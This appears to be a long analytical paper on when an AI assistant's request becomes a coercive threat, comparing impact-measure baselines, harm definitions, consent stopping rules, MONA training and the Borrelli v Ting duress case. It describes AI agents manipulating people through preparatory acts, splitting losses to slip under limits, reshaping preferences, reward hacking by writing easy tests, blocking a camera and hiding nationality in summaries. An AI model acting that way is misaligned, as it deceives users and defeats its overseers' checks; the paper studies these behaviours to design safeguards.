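The stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting, and for a time it looked like the best choice. Its critics first questioned its assumption that inaction is harmless. Lindner and colleagues accept this assumption for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself.

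An assistant that pays someone's bills is more like the driver than the cleaning robot. If it stops, the storage contract will lapse at the next renewal. It can truthfully tell the woman this and ask to move her records instead. The never-acted and stepwise baselines are then both 3, and the request is an offer, even though the assistant was meant to send the payment.

Lindner and colleagues would replace inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, but they add that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. The car's policy might be to follow the road, and the assistant's would presumably be to keep paying the bills. But we choose the assistant's policy because paying the bills is its job, so the baseline now depends on a judgement about what the assistant is supposed to do.

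A later experiment illustrates that a penalty for side effects does not give an agent a motive to help. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based a gridworld on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. In the simplest version with a trapped person, an agent given only its task reward and a side-effects penalty left 99.7% of the vats whole and rescued the person 0.3% of the time. When the researchers added a reward based on the agent imagining itself in the person's place, it rescued the person 99.8% of the time.

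Krakovna herself, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika, described another fault in the stepwise baseline. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, it stays open by default, so the agent has no incentive to close it on the way out. Lindner and colleagues discuss a version from another 2020 paper by Krakovna and others, in which wind blows in through the open door and knocks over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Similarly, the stepwise baseline gives an assistant that has cancelled a contract no reason to restore it before asking.

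Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. Lindner and colleagues distinguish it from the offsetting in the Vase environment by what the agent undoes. The open door was only a means to the shopping, whereas the intact vase was the reason for the task. The never-acted baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline discourages both, so they concluded that the field needed a new baseline. They suggested using a causal graph of the environment to protect the effects of completing the task, and letting the agent undo the rest. By that standard, an assistant should restore a contract it cancelled along the way but leave in place the help it gave on purpose.

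A reader of Vika's post raised a more basic worry, that the baseline in some of her examples is what should happen, while in others it is something that should not, such as a car running over a pedestrian because the agent did not brake. Vika replied that the baseline represents "what happens by default" and serves to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what ought to happen usually requires human input about the particular environment, which this research tries to avoid. Her answer is reasonable for a penalty on side effects, but it works much less well for consent, because a test for threats has to determine whether someone may be left with a given outcome.

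Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the baselines again in *Low-impact agency* and found a problem with each. They thought some short-term offsetting might be desirable, as with the door, but warned against reversing changes from long ago, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. This problem grows with time for the never-acted baseline. After a week, it is fairly clear what the woman would have had without the assistant. After five years, she may have changed jobs and sold her old computer because she had the assistant's help, and a claim about her life without it is mostly guesswork.

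Naiff and Goel also observed that an agent computes both the baseline and the deviation with its own model of the world, so it has an incentive to adopt a model in which its impact looks small. The woman's assistant, for example, might adopt a model in which the old provider was about to fail. That would lower the never-acted baseline to 3 and turn the assistant's request into an offer.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the never-acted baseline to judge how good the result is. This is closer to what a consent test does than the approach in the side-effects papers, which used the baseline to limit how much an agent changes. The paper defines baseline value as the expected value, by the designer's own preferences, of the future in which nobody deploys the agent, and it calls an agent that does worse than this detrimental. People go on improving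 things in that future. So if the woman would have negotiated a contract worth 12 by now without the assistant, her never-acted baseline is 12, and leaving her with the original 10 is a loss.

They do not treat everything below baseline value as a catastrophe, since even a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it. To measure how severe a shortfall is, they add a second reference point, the value of a future unrelated to what people want, and ask how far the agent has moved the world towards that future. Consent raises a similar problem of degree, since a trivial threat may leave an agreement valid.

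### Five cases

The baselines are easier to compare if we apply them all to the same cases. In each case, the woman's storage was worth 10 to her when the assistant started work.

- **Case A.** The assistant cancels the contract without authority and then asks to move her records. If she refuses, she has 3.
- **Case B.** The assistant does nothing to the contract, but the provider closes anyway. If she refuses the move, she has 3.
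- **Case C.** The assistant had a duty to renew the contract and did not. It then asks to move the records, and refusing leaves her with 3.
- **Case D.** She had earlier told the assistant to cancel the contract, knowing that this would leave her with 3. It did so, and now asks to move the records.
- **Case E.** The assistant promised to organise her records and did, which raised the value of her storage from 10 to 15. It now says that it will undo this work unless she lets it share her usage data with another company. Sharing would cost her 2, so she can have 13 by agreeing or 10 by refusing.

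She will say yes in all five. The table gives the value of each baseline and the verdict that follows from it.

| Case | Refusal outcome | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise, at the request | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Assistant cancels | 3 | 10, threat | 10, threat | 3, offer (wrong) | 10, threat |
| B. Provider closes | 3 | 10, threat (wrong) | 3, offer | 3, offer | 3, offer |
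| C. Assistant fails to renew | 3 | 10, threat | 3, offer (wrong) | 3, offer (wrong) | 10, threat |
| D. She authorised the cancellation | 3 | 10, threat (wrong) | 10, threat (wrong) | 3, offer | 3, offer |
| E. Assistant will withdraw promised help | 10 | 10, offer (wrong) | 10, offer (wrong) | 15, threat | 15, threat |

"Wrong" here means contrary to the judgement most people would probably make once they knew the history. Nobody has tested how most people would judge these five cases, and a different set would produce a different count of errors. The totals therefore mean little, and the reasons for the errors are more informative.

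Measuring from the starting state gives the wrong verdict in cases B and D because the result does not depend on who changed the woman's situation. She ends up below 10 whether the cause is a closure by the provider or a cancellation she ordered. In case E, this method misses a real loss because the threat would take away what she has gained since the start, but only return her to where she began. Both errors occur because the starting point is fixed, so it cannot move down when her situation properly worsens or up when it properly improves.

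The never-acted baseline handles case B correctly. The provider would have closed even if the assistant had never acted, so the assistant is not responsible for the closure. But this baseline removes everything the assistant did, including the cancellation she wanted in case D and the help it owed her in case E. In case C there is nothing to remove, because the assistant's fault was a failure to act.

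The verdict on Case C would change if "never acted" meant that she had never had an assistant. She would then probably have renewed the contract herself, so the baseline would be 10 and the request would be a threat. That verdict is right, but it depends on her habits. A forgetful woman would have let the contract lapse, so her baseline would be 3, and the request would not count as a threat even though her assistant had broken the same undertaking. An assistant's duty to renew is surely no weaker towards someone who hired it because she forgets things.

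The stepwise baseline makes the fewest errors. It is right in case E, where the only thing to remove is the threat, and in case D, where the cancellation was legitimate. It is wrong in cases A and C, where the assistant worsened her position before it spoke, and these are the most damaging errors a rule about preparatory actions could make. It also gets case D right for a poor reason, since it would give the same verdict if she had never authorised anything, as case A shows.

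Combining the baselines helps only partly. A rule could treat a proposal as a threat if refusing leaves the woman below either the never-acted or the stepwise baseline. This corrects the stepwise baseline's error in case A and the never-acted baseline's error in case E, without changing the result in case B. The rule still gives the wrong result in cases C and D because they depend on a duty and an authorisation, neither of which can be inferred from even a detailed account of where her records are stored or what would have happened to them.

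An idea in Vika's post suggests a better repair. For an agent that earns rewards only occasionally, Vika proposes restarting the never-acted baseline from the last rewarded state, so that the agent has no reason to undo work already rewarded. A consent rule might likewise restart the baseline from the last step the woman approved. In its simple form this is easy to exploit, because the assistant could cancel the contract, then get her approval to correct a misspelled name, which would move the baseline past the cancellation. It would be safer to go back through the history and remove only the acts she had not authorised. This gives the right verdict in four cases, since it removes the cancellation in case A, keeps it in case D, keeps the organised records in case E, and makes no difference to case B. Case C is still wrong, because removing acts cannot add a renewal that never took place.

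Such a baseline is no longer purely factual, because someone has to decide which of her authorisations were valid. The assistant may have obtained an earlier one by the same method that makes the latest one doubtful. But the baseline doesn't require a full account of what she is entitled to, and an assistant that kept proper records could supply most of the information.

The moralized baseline is right in every row because we chose the entitlements in the last column to fit the verdicts that seemed correct. We put 10 in case C because the assistant had a duty to renew. If it had merely been in the habit of renewing, her entitlement might be 3 and the request would be an offer. We put 15 in case E because the assistant had promised to organise her records. If that had been a favour it was free to withdraw, her entitlement would be 10 and the same words would be an offer. An observer who could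 see only her records and her contracts could not tell these versions apart. Even if the philosophical case for a moralized baseline is strong, a program cannot apply one until somebody has specified who owes what to whom.

### The default action in definitions of harm

Researchers who define harm for AI systems have met the same difficulty. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action by comparing what a person got with what she would have got had the agent taken some default action. For each way that things might have gone they calculate

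max(0, value under the default action − actual value),

and then average over the possibilities. This is the shortfall formula again, but they take the average last, and that can change the answer.

Suppose the old provider had a 70% chance of failing without warning, which would have lost the woman her records and left her with 0. Otherwise she would have kept her 10. The average value of the contract was then 0.3 × 10 = 3, the same as the storage she has after the cancellation. If we compare averages, refusing leaves her no worse off, so the request is an offer. By the formula of Richens and colleagues, the cancellation has an expected harm of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 and an expected benefit of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. These are equal, but the harm occurs only if the old provider would have survived, and the benefit only if it would have failed. She might reasonably object to an assistant that took this gamble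 with her contract without asking.

Their paper also covers a case where the never-acted baseline fails. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so a simple comparison implies that Alice did him no harm. The same could happen with two AI agents. If one cancels the woman's contract on Monday, and another would otherwise have cancelled it on Tuesday, she would still have 3 if the first had never acted. Richens and colleagues would hold the second agent's behaviour fixed at what it actually did, which was to cancel nothing. The baseline then returns to 10, and the request is a threat again.

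Richens and colleagues do not recommend this step in every case. Suppose Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death and there is no other way to stop her. The causal structure can be identical to that of a theft that prevents a larger theft. Yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob but that Alice, all things considered, did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that these are two different questions about harm, and that we cannot determine which one to ask from the causal model alone.

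Richens and colleagues' examples of default actions come close to case C. A doctor who fails in a duty to treat a patient harms him, because the default is the treatment that clinical guidelines require. A bystander with no such duty can do nothing without harming the patient, because doing nothing is his default. A shop clerk who withholds golf clubs that Bob has already paid for harms him, but a stranger who gives him no clubs does not. The duty or the payment determines the default, which the calculation takes as an input. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not provide a method for determining the desired default action". They regard the choice of default as part of the question, much as a drug trial has to specify whether it compares a treatment with a placebo or with the standard medicine.

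*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that needs a similar input. It adds a value for each outcome and a default utility to an ordinary causal model. The default utility is the level against which to judge how the person fared. Choosing between 10 and 3 as the default for the woman's storage would raise the dispute about the assistant's request again.

A scientist who chooses the wrong comparison for a drug trial can publish the choice and let others criticise it. But an assistant that chose the default against which its own requests are judged could pick, each time, one that made the request count as an offer. Someone else would have to set the default before the assistant began to act.

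## Formal models: whether the rule must cover the steps before the request

Once the baseline is fixed, we still have to decide which of the agent's acts to compare with it. Under the simplest consent rule, the assistant may move the woman's records only if she has said yes. The rule doesn't cover cancelling a contract, so the assistant can do that without asking anyone. A causal diagram shows why an agent that needs her yes would gain from cancelling the contract.

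### Why an agent gains from controlling the answer

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to work out what an AI system has reason to influence. Some nodes in such a diagram stand for the agent's decisions, some for the utility it pursues, and the rest for other features of the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. A simple diagram of the records example is a single chain:

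cancel or not → value of refusing → her answer → records moved

The last node is the assistant's utility. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by asking what would happen if X alone were different. Suppose the agent follows its best policy. We reset X to the value it would have had under another decision, and leave the other effects of the agent's decision as they were. There is an incentive to control X if, for every best policy,

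expected utility with X reset ≠ expected utility.

Suppose the move is worth 5 to the assistant. Its best policy is to cancel the contract, because the woman then agrees and the assistant gets 5. If we reset the value of refusing to 10, as though the contract were still running, she refuses and the assistant gets 0. The assistant therefore has an incentive to control the value of refusing.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path shows only that the incentive is possible. The arrows would be the same if refusing had been worth only 4 to the woman from the start, but she would then have accepted a move worth 6 anyway, and the assistant would have gained nothing by cancelling. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It is most useful for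 ruling incentives out, because there can be none without a path.

A fuller diagram would have more paths to her answer, for example through her beliefs, her tiredness or the time she has to decide. A ban on false statements closes only some of the paths through her beliefs.

The consent rule adds the arrow from her answer to the move. Without the rule, the assistant would have no reason to influence her answer, but only because it could move the records whatever she said, so this is a poor reason to drop the rule. But if the rule covers only the final act, the assistant can use any earlier act to get her to say yes.

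### Seven small steps

The stepwise baseline counts the loss of 7 at the moment the contract is cancelled, but only if it is applied to every act and not just to the request.

Suppose instead that the assistant works gradually, in seven steps that include letting a loyalty discount lapse, giving up a spare backup, and accepting a smaller storage allowance. Each step lowers the value of refusing by 1, taking it from 10 to 3. If nothing else changes, the one-step losses add up to 7, the same as for the single cancellation.

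The totals agree for any number of steps. Let V(T, k) be the value of refusing at the time T of the request if the agent takes its first k steps and then does nothing. Step k costs the woman

V(T, k − 1) − V(T, k).

When we add these costs over n steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

V(T, 0) − V(T, n).

The losses at each step add up to the never-acted baseline minus what she would actually get by refusing. Measuring step by step therefore gives the same total as measuring from the start, provided we check every step and keep a running total. The two methods give different totals when a rule checks only some steps or doesn't carry earlier losses forward. Checking each step as it happens also lets someone stop the assistant before it finishes.

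The equality holds only if we value every step at the same time T. Suppose the provider goes bankrupt after the third step, and the bankruptcy would have left the woman with 3 whatever the assistant had done. A record kept as the steps happen shows a loss of 3, but a comparison at the time of the request with the baseline in which the assistant never acted shows no loss. The record still matters for compensation, since she had worse storage until the bankruptcy, but the assistant's steps no longer explain why she says yes.

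Most practical rules ignore small losses, so they can miss a large loss that is divided into small steps. A rule that tolerates a loss of 1 per step allows all seven steps, but her answer changes after the fifth, when refusing is worth 5 and moving is worth 6. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1 doesn't help, since the assistant can divide the same damage into seventy steps.

Averages can hide harm in a similar way. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove in *G-CARB* that an agent's rate of harmful steps can stay within a tolerance while the share of whole tasks that contain harm exceeds it. For example, suppose half of an agent's tasks consist of nine harmless steps followed by a harmful one, and the other half consist of ten harmless steps. At most 10% of the steps in any task are harmful, but half of the tasks contain harm.

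Yu and colleagues also found this problem in logged runs of two language-model agents that faced malicious instructions hidden in their tools' outputs. A safety gate set to limit the rate of harmful steps kept that rate within its limit, but at three of the four settings they showed, harm occurred in as many tasks as with no gate. Gates set to limit harm over the whole task kept that harm within the limit on average. The step-rate gate was also given less of each task's history, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what the gate measured.

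### The regress objection

Even if earlier steps can spoil consent, a rule requiring an agent to get consent for every step that changes someone's options would lead to an infinite regress. Nearly every act changes someone's options, including asking, since a request gives the woman a decision to make and takes up her time. The assistant would then need consent to ask, consent to ask for that consent, and so on.

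Counting only losses in the refusal outcome stops the regress in most cases. If the assistant asks an ordinary question and she says no, she is where she was before it asked. But some requests lower the refusal outcome. For example, the assistant might copy in her employer when it asks whether he may see her records. If she refuses, he may wonder what she is hiding. That kind of request needs the same scrutiny as a cancellation, though asking her privately first would avoid the problem.

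A rule that required consent for every small loss would still be impractical. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the dilemma: with too many prompts, people approve reflexively, and with too few, an agent can do irreversible damage. So a consent rule needs a stopping point, and there are at least five candidates:

1. The person approves the whole plan in advance.
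2. The person approves any step that would take her total loss beyond a cumulative limit.
3. The agent takes no step because it makes approval likelier.
4. The agent keeps refusal as good as if it had never acted.
5. The agent discloses what it has done and restores what she lost before it asks.

The table applies these rules to four acts, with the limit in the second rule set at 3. In the last column, the woman prefers her old service by only 1, and the assistant lowers the refusal outcome by 2 to win her agreement.

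| Rule | Cancels to save a fee | Cancels on her orders | Improves the new service to win a yes | Takes away 2 to win a close decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | Stopped unless in the plan | Allowed | Stopped unless in the plan (wrong) | Stopped unless in the plan |
| Cumulative limit | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed (wrong) |
| Ban by purpose | Allowed (wrong) | Allowed | Stopped (wrong) | Stopped |
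| Refusal kept as good | Stopped | Stopped (wrong) | Allowed | Stopped |
| Disclose and restore | Must repair before asking | Must repair before asking (wrong) | Allowed | Must repair before asking |

### What each stopping rule costs

If a person approves the whole plan before any step is taken, those steps cannot have produced the approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the same ordering for training. The agent proposes an action, a supervisor rates it, and the agent acts only after the rating, so the action cannot corrupt its own rating. An action taken before the proposal could still corrupt the rating, so the assistant must present its plan before it starts to prepare.

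The drawback of a whole-plan rule is that the assistant has to know its plan and stick to it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan, without constantly interrupting the user. These aims conflict under a whole-plan rule, because every unforeseen step requires a new approval. A vague plan avoids the interruptions but permits too much. If the woman approves "sort out my storage", the assistant may claim that she approved the cancellation. Even a precise plan can go out of date. Suppose she approves it when moving is worth 11, but after the cancellation the new service raises its prices until moving is worth 6. She approved both steps, but would not have agreed to give up a contract worth 10 for a move worth 6.

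A cumulative limit interrupts her less often. With a limit of 3, the assistant can take three of the seven steps before it has to ask. Refusing is then worth 7, and she still turns down a move worth 6. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests a comparable limit on financial risk in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company's limit on total exposure was $250,000. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, checks on individual orders approved every purchase. Total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit, and reached 48 times the limit with a thousand agents. A shared running balance kept every run within the limit, even when an attacker split one large transfer into many small ones. A similar balance for consent could cover a company that has one agent cancel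 the contract and another make the request.

Although safe, the shared balance admitted only 14% of the purchases prompted by the alert when its budget was set at the company's limit. Its safety also depends on correct estimates of each loss. *CASEL* (2026) describes a similar ledger for agents that use software tools and proves that expected harm stays within the budget if no estimate falls below the true expected harm. If the assistant recorded each loss of 1 as 0.4, all seven steps would add up to 2.8 and stay within a limit of 3. Even with correct estimates, a limit of 3 that resets every month permits the full loss of 7 in three months.

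No single limit suits every decision. In the original example, she prefers her old service by 4, so any limit below 4 keeps her answer at no. If she preferred it by only 1, a limit of 3 would let the assistant change her answer without asking about any of the steps.

As an alternative to a numerical limit, *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent pause to ask before any binding commitment or high-impact change that the user has not clearly approved. A policy tied to particular tools, rather than the model's own judgement, would determine which acts require a pause. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, enforcing these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, with usability of 75% to 92% on authorised scenarios. Such a policy would probably catch the cancellation but could easily miss a lapsed discount.

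The ban on steps taken because they make approval more likely targets the control incentive most directly, but it is difficult to prove why an agent acted. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. An incentive exists if a behaviour increases the system's reward in training, even if the system never learns to exploit it. Intent requires something we can understand as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. The definitions of intent they review are hard to apply without access to the agent's utility function and world model, and language models have no readily accessible world model.

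They also discuss tests that change an agent's situation to see whether its behaviour adapts. An evaluator could give the assistant some simulated users who want to move and others who don't. If it cancelled contracts only for the reluctant ones, it would probably be doing so to get their approval. But an assistant might learn in training to cancel before every request, because cancelling tended to produce a yes. It would then treat both groups alike and pass the test.

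Even with perfect evidence of purpose, this ban would allow the assistant to cancel the contract to save a fee. It would also stop the assistant from improving the new service to make it more attractive. Restricting the ban to steps that make the outcome of refusing worse corrects only the second error.

If refusing must leave her as well off as if the assistant had never acted, the assistant gains nothing by cancelling. She will turn down a move worth 6 when refusing is still worth 10. But the assistant has to estimate how her life would have gone without it, and it cannot follow her order to end a contract if that would leave her worse off. An exception for acts she validly authorised solves the second problem, though someone then has to judge whether her authorisations were valid. The rule also misses losses from inaction, such as a failure to renew a contract, unless the comparison includes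 the assistant's duties.

### Disclosure and restoration

The assistant may have to both tell the woman about the cancellation and restore the option she lost by reopening the contract. Disclosure alone leaves refusing worth 3, and reopening the contract without telling her hides a breach that she may want to act on.

An ordinary request shows only the next step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request reveals the problem. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

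| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| A conventional prompt | 55.0% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% |
| The same facts, linked to show the combined effect | 24.2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the facts may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate was compatible with no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the linked version. This matters for gradual preparation, which may also involve a long chain. The study tested whether people notice a broken instruction, not whether they have a good alternative, so it supports only the disclosure half of the rule.

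A disclosure should come from a record that the agent cannot edit, which is why Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor. Such a record may be difficult to assemble. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that a supervisor may see only the final output and someone else may control the logs of what happened earlier.

Restoration is impossible when the old terms are permanently gone. As Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, an early irreversible act can limit which corrections remain possible. In that case the rule needs an exception, because a ban on asking would leave the woman with storage worth 3. The rule also shouldn't require restoration when she ordered the cancellation herself.

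Giving full credit for repairs creates another problem, because the assistant can still expect to gain from cancelling the contract. Suppose it gains 5 if nobody notices the cancellation, and loses 1 by repairing the damage if somebody does. With an even chance of detection, its expected gain from cancelling is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. Yu and colleagues use a harm ledger in which entries stay even after a later recovery, and they note that giving credit for repairs would require a different measure. A consent rule could let the assistant ask once it has restored the contract, but keep the cancellation on record for later decisions about how much freedom the assistant should have.

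### When the agent can change what she wants

All these calculations hold the woman's preferences fixed. Instead of cancelling the contract, the assistant could spend months making her dissatisfied with it, until she values her old service at 5 instead of 10. She would then agree to move, and by her new preferences refusing was never worth more than 5. Judging refusal by her initial preferences seems to solve this, since it is still worth 10 by that measure.

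Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that initial preferences are an unreliable guide when an agent can change what people want. They model a person with several possible sets of preferences, which can rate the same event differently. In their model, an agent influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. This definition applies the never-acted baseline to preferences instead of circumstances.

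They use constructed examples to show three problems with optimising for a person's initial preferences. One is lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy material, and to draw him back if he loses interest. A consent rule that ignored every later change would have a similar fault. It would still treat the woman's old service as worth 10 to her after she had seen sound evidence of its security flaws.

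The other two problems appear in the case of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, but he then dislikes the life. So optimising for his initial preferences gives the assistant a reason to change them. It also leaves him dissatisfied at every later moment, and Carroll and colleagues note that the dissatisfaction in such examples can be arbitrarily severe.

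Judging each outcome by the preferences a person has at the time is no safer. In another version of Bob's case, he starts out disliking conspiracy material, so the first exposure scores −100, but it changes him, and each later one scores 100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur does best by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for settings with two sets of preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, influence is the best policy for a system that plans far enough ahead.

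They compare eight objectives, and each either permits undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. The most cautious requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the woman's case, moving is worth 6 by either set of preferences, while staying is worth 10 by her old ones and 5 by her new ones. The test blocks the move because it is worse than staying by her old preferences. If moving were worth 11 by both sets, the test would allow it. In many of their examples only inaction passes, although the person might have welcomed some of the changes.

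The woman might receive the same evidence of security flaws through honest advice or through a campaign of selective reports, and her valuations could shift identically in both cases. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story behind a model, without changing its mathematics, can make the same influence seem desirable. A consent rule therefore has to examine how the agent changed her preferences as well as how much.

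### Taking away the reason to prepare

Designers can also try to remove the control incentive, which leaves less for a rule to cover. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts it chooses can affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so it may have an incentive to make those opinions easier to exploit. They suggest basing the reward instead on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward.

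An assistant could be rewarded according to a forecast of what the woman would have answered with her contract intact. Cancelling the contract would not raise that reward, as long as the forecast was not based on answers people gave after a cancellation. She would still have to say yes before the move, because a prediction that someone would agree is not consent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a more general method. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow, so an assistant can learn to cancel now because a yes comes later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action to maximise only

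immediate reward + overseer's rating of how useful the action will be later.

The rating is the overseer's judgement during training, not the affected person's agreement, and it must not depend on what actually happens after the action. According to their theorem, an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the rating of its current action.

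They tested the method in three settings that tempt an agent to prepare the ground for a later reward:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning it wrote correct but very easy tests, and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA its decisions did not depend on nationality.
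- In a gridworld, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long planning horizon it blocked the camera with one box and scored twice. With MONA it pushed in a single box, as intended.

The easy tests most closely resemble preparatory actions, because the model's first step made its second step easier. In the records example, MONA would give the cancellation no credit for the woman's later agreement. But this helps only if the overseer rates the cancellation badly. An overseer who cares only about finishing the migration might foresee that the woman would then agree, and rate the cancellation highly for that reason.

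The rating also must not depend on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, and the agent went back to hiding nationality. An overseer who rated the cancellation by simulating whether the woman then said yes would probably restore the incentive too.

Ratings that satisfy these conditions may be difficult to automate. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the gridworld's released data that ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. With MONA's exact ratings, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced those ratings with ones from a trained model, the best agent never exploited the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were short pilot runs in which the agent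 mostly failed to learn the task, so they are weak evidence of what longer training would achieve.

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tried another way of protecting ratings. Their agent asked for a rating of one action while it carried out another, choosing the two independently. They could guarantee that the agent had no incentive to tamper only if tampering shifted all ratings in a given situation by the same amount. The cancellation doesn't meet that condition, because it makes one particular request more acceptable and leaves the woman's answers to other requests unchanged.

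MONA removes the training incentive to spread a scheme over several steps, but not the incentive to complete one in a single step. An assistant that cancelled the contract and sent the request in one scripted action could still be rewarded for her yes within that step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

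## Court decisions on agreements signed under created pressure

Judges cannot leave the choice of baseline open, because they have to decide whether an agreement binds the people who signed it. In English law, the main doctrine about agreements signed under commercial pressure is economic duress. Until the 1970s, the usual view was that only threats to a person's body could undo a contract. Judges then began to accept that financial pressure could do so too, typically when one party threatened to break an existing contract unless the other paid more. Hodge and Burrows (2021), in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd*, set out three things that the person who gave in has to prove:

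1. The other party applied illegitimate pressure.
2. The pressure caused the agreement.
3. There was no reasonable alternative to giving in.

Lawyers still argue cases in these terms. Bird (2026), in *GB Europe Management Services Limited v RMH Asset GmbH*, reports that counsel in a loan dispute put the same three requirements to the court.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which pressure is "illegitimate". Nearly every contract involves some pressure, so pressure is not illegitimate in itself. A threat to do something unlawful usually is illegitimate, and in rare cases judges find that a threat to do something lawful is too. Lawyers call this lawful act duress.

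Duress makes a contract voidable, which means it stands until the victim withdraws from it. She can lose the right to withdraw by accepting the agreement once the pressure has ended. In a leading 1980s case, which Burrows quotes, Lord Diplock explained that the law lets the victim revoke her apparent consent because of how the other party obtained it, even if she understood exactly what she was agreeing to.

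### Borrelli v Ting

Akai Holdings, an electronics group registered in Bermuda, had reported assets of more than $2 billion in January 1999. It collapsed later that year, owing over $1 billion more than it owned, and liquidators took over to investigate and recover money for its creditors. Lord Saville (2010), giving the Privy Council's judgment in *Cosimo Borelli and others v James Henry Ting and others*, describes how the former chairman, James Henry Ting, obstructed them. The Privy Council, which sits in London, hears final appeals from Bermuda.

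The books for the three years before the collapse were missing. Ting had a legal duty to help, but he missed meetings and ignored questions. The liquidators were also short of money. They planned to raise about HK$46.6 million by transferring Akai's stock exchange listing to another company, Hang Ten. The transfer needed approval from Akai's shareholders and then from a court.

Ting controlled two companies that held 5.2% of the shares. At the shareholders' meeting on 25 November 2002, the chairman turned away the lawyers who had come to vote on the companies' behalf, because Ting had not authorised them in the proper form. Ting, who was in Shanghai, had someone in Hong Kong prepare backdated board resolutions and forge his signature on them. His companies then cast enough votes against the plan to defeat it. The chairman marked those votes as disputed, leaving a court to decide whether they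 counted.

Hang Ten could withdraw if the shareholders did not approve the plan by 31 December, and the stock exchange would not accept another buyer. Ting denied the forgery and got his messenger to swear falsely that the signatures were genuine. One judge stepped aside after Ting objected to him, the next broke her arm, and a third stepped aside after further objections. By then there was no time for a hearing.

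On 30 December the liquidators gave in. Ting's companies dropped their opposition, and in return the liquidators promised never to bring any claim against him over Akai, "known or unknown", and to stop any investigation aimed at bringing one. They received their money the next day. In 2005 they gained access to documents that the Hong Kong police had seized, and in 2006 they accused Ting in court of misappropriating about HK$407.8 million. He replied that they had promised not to sue.

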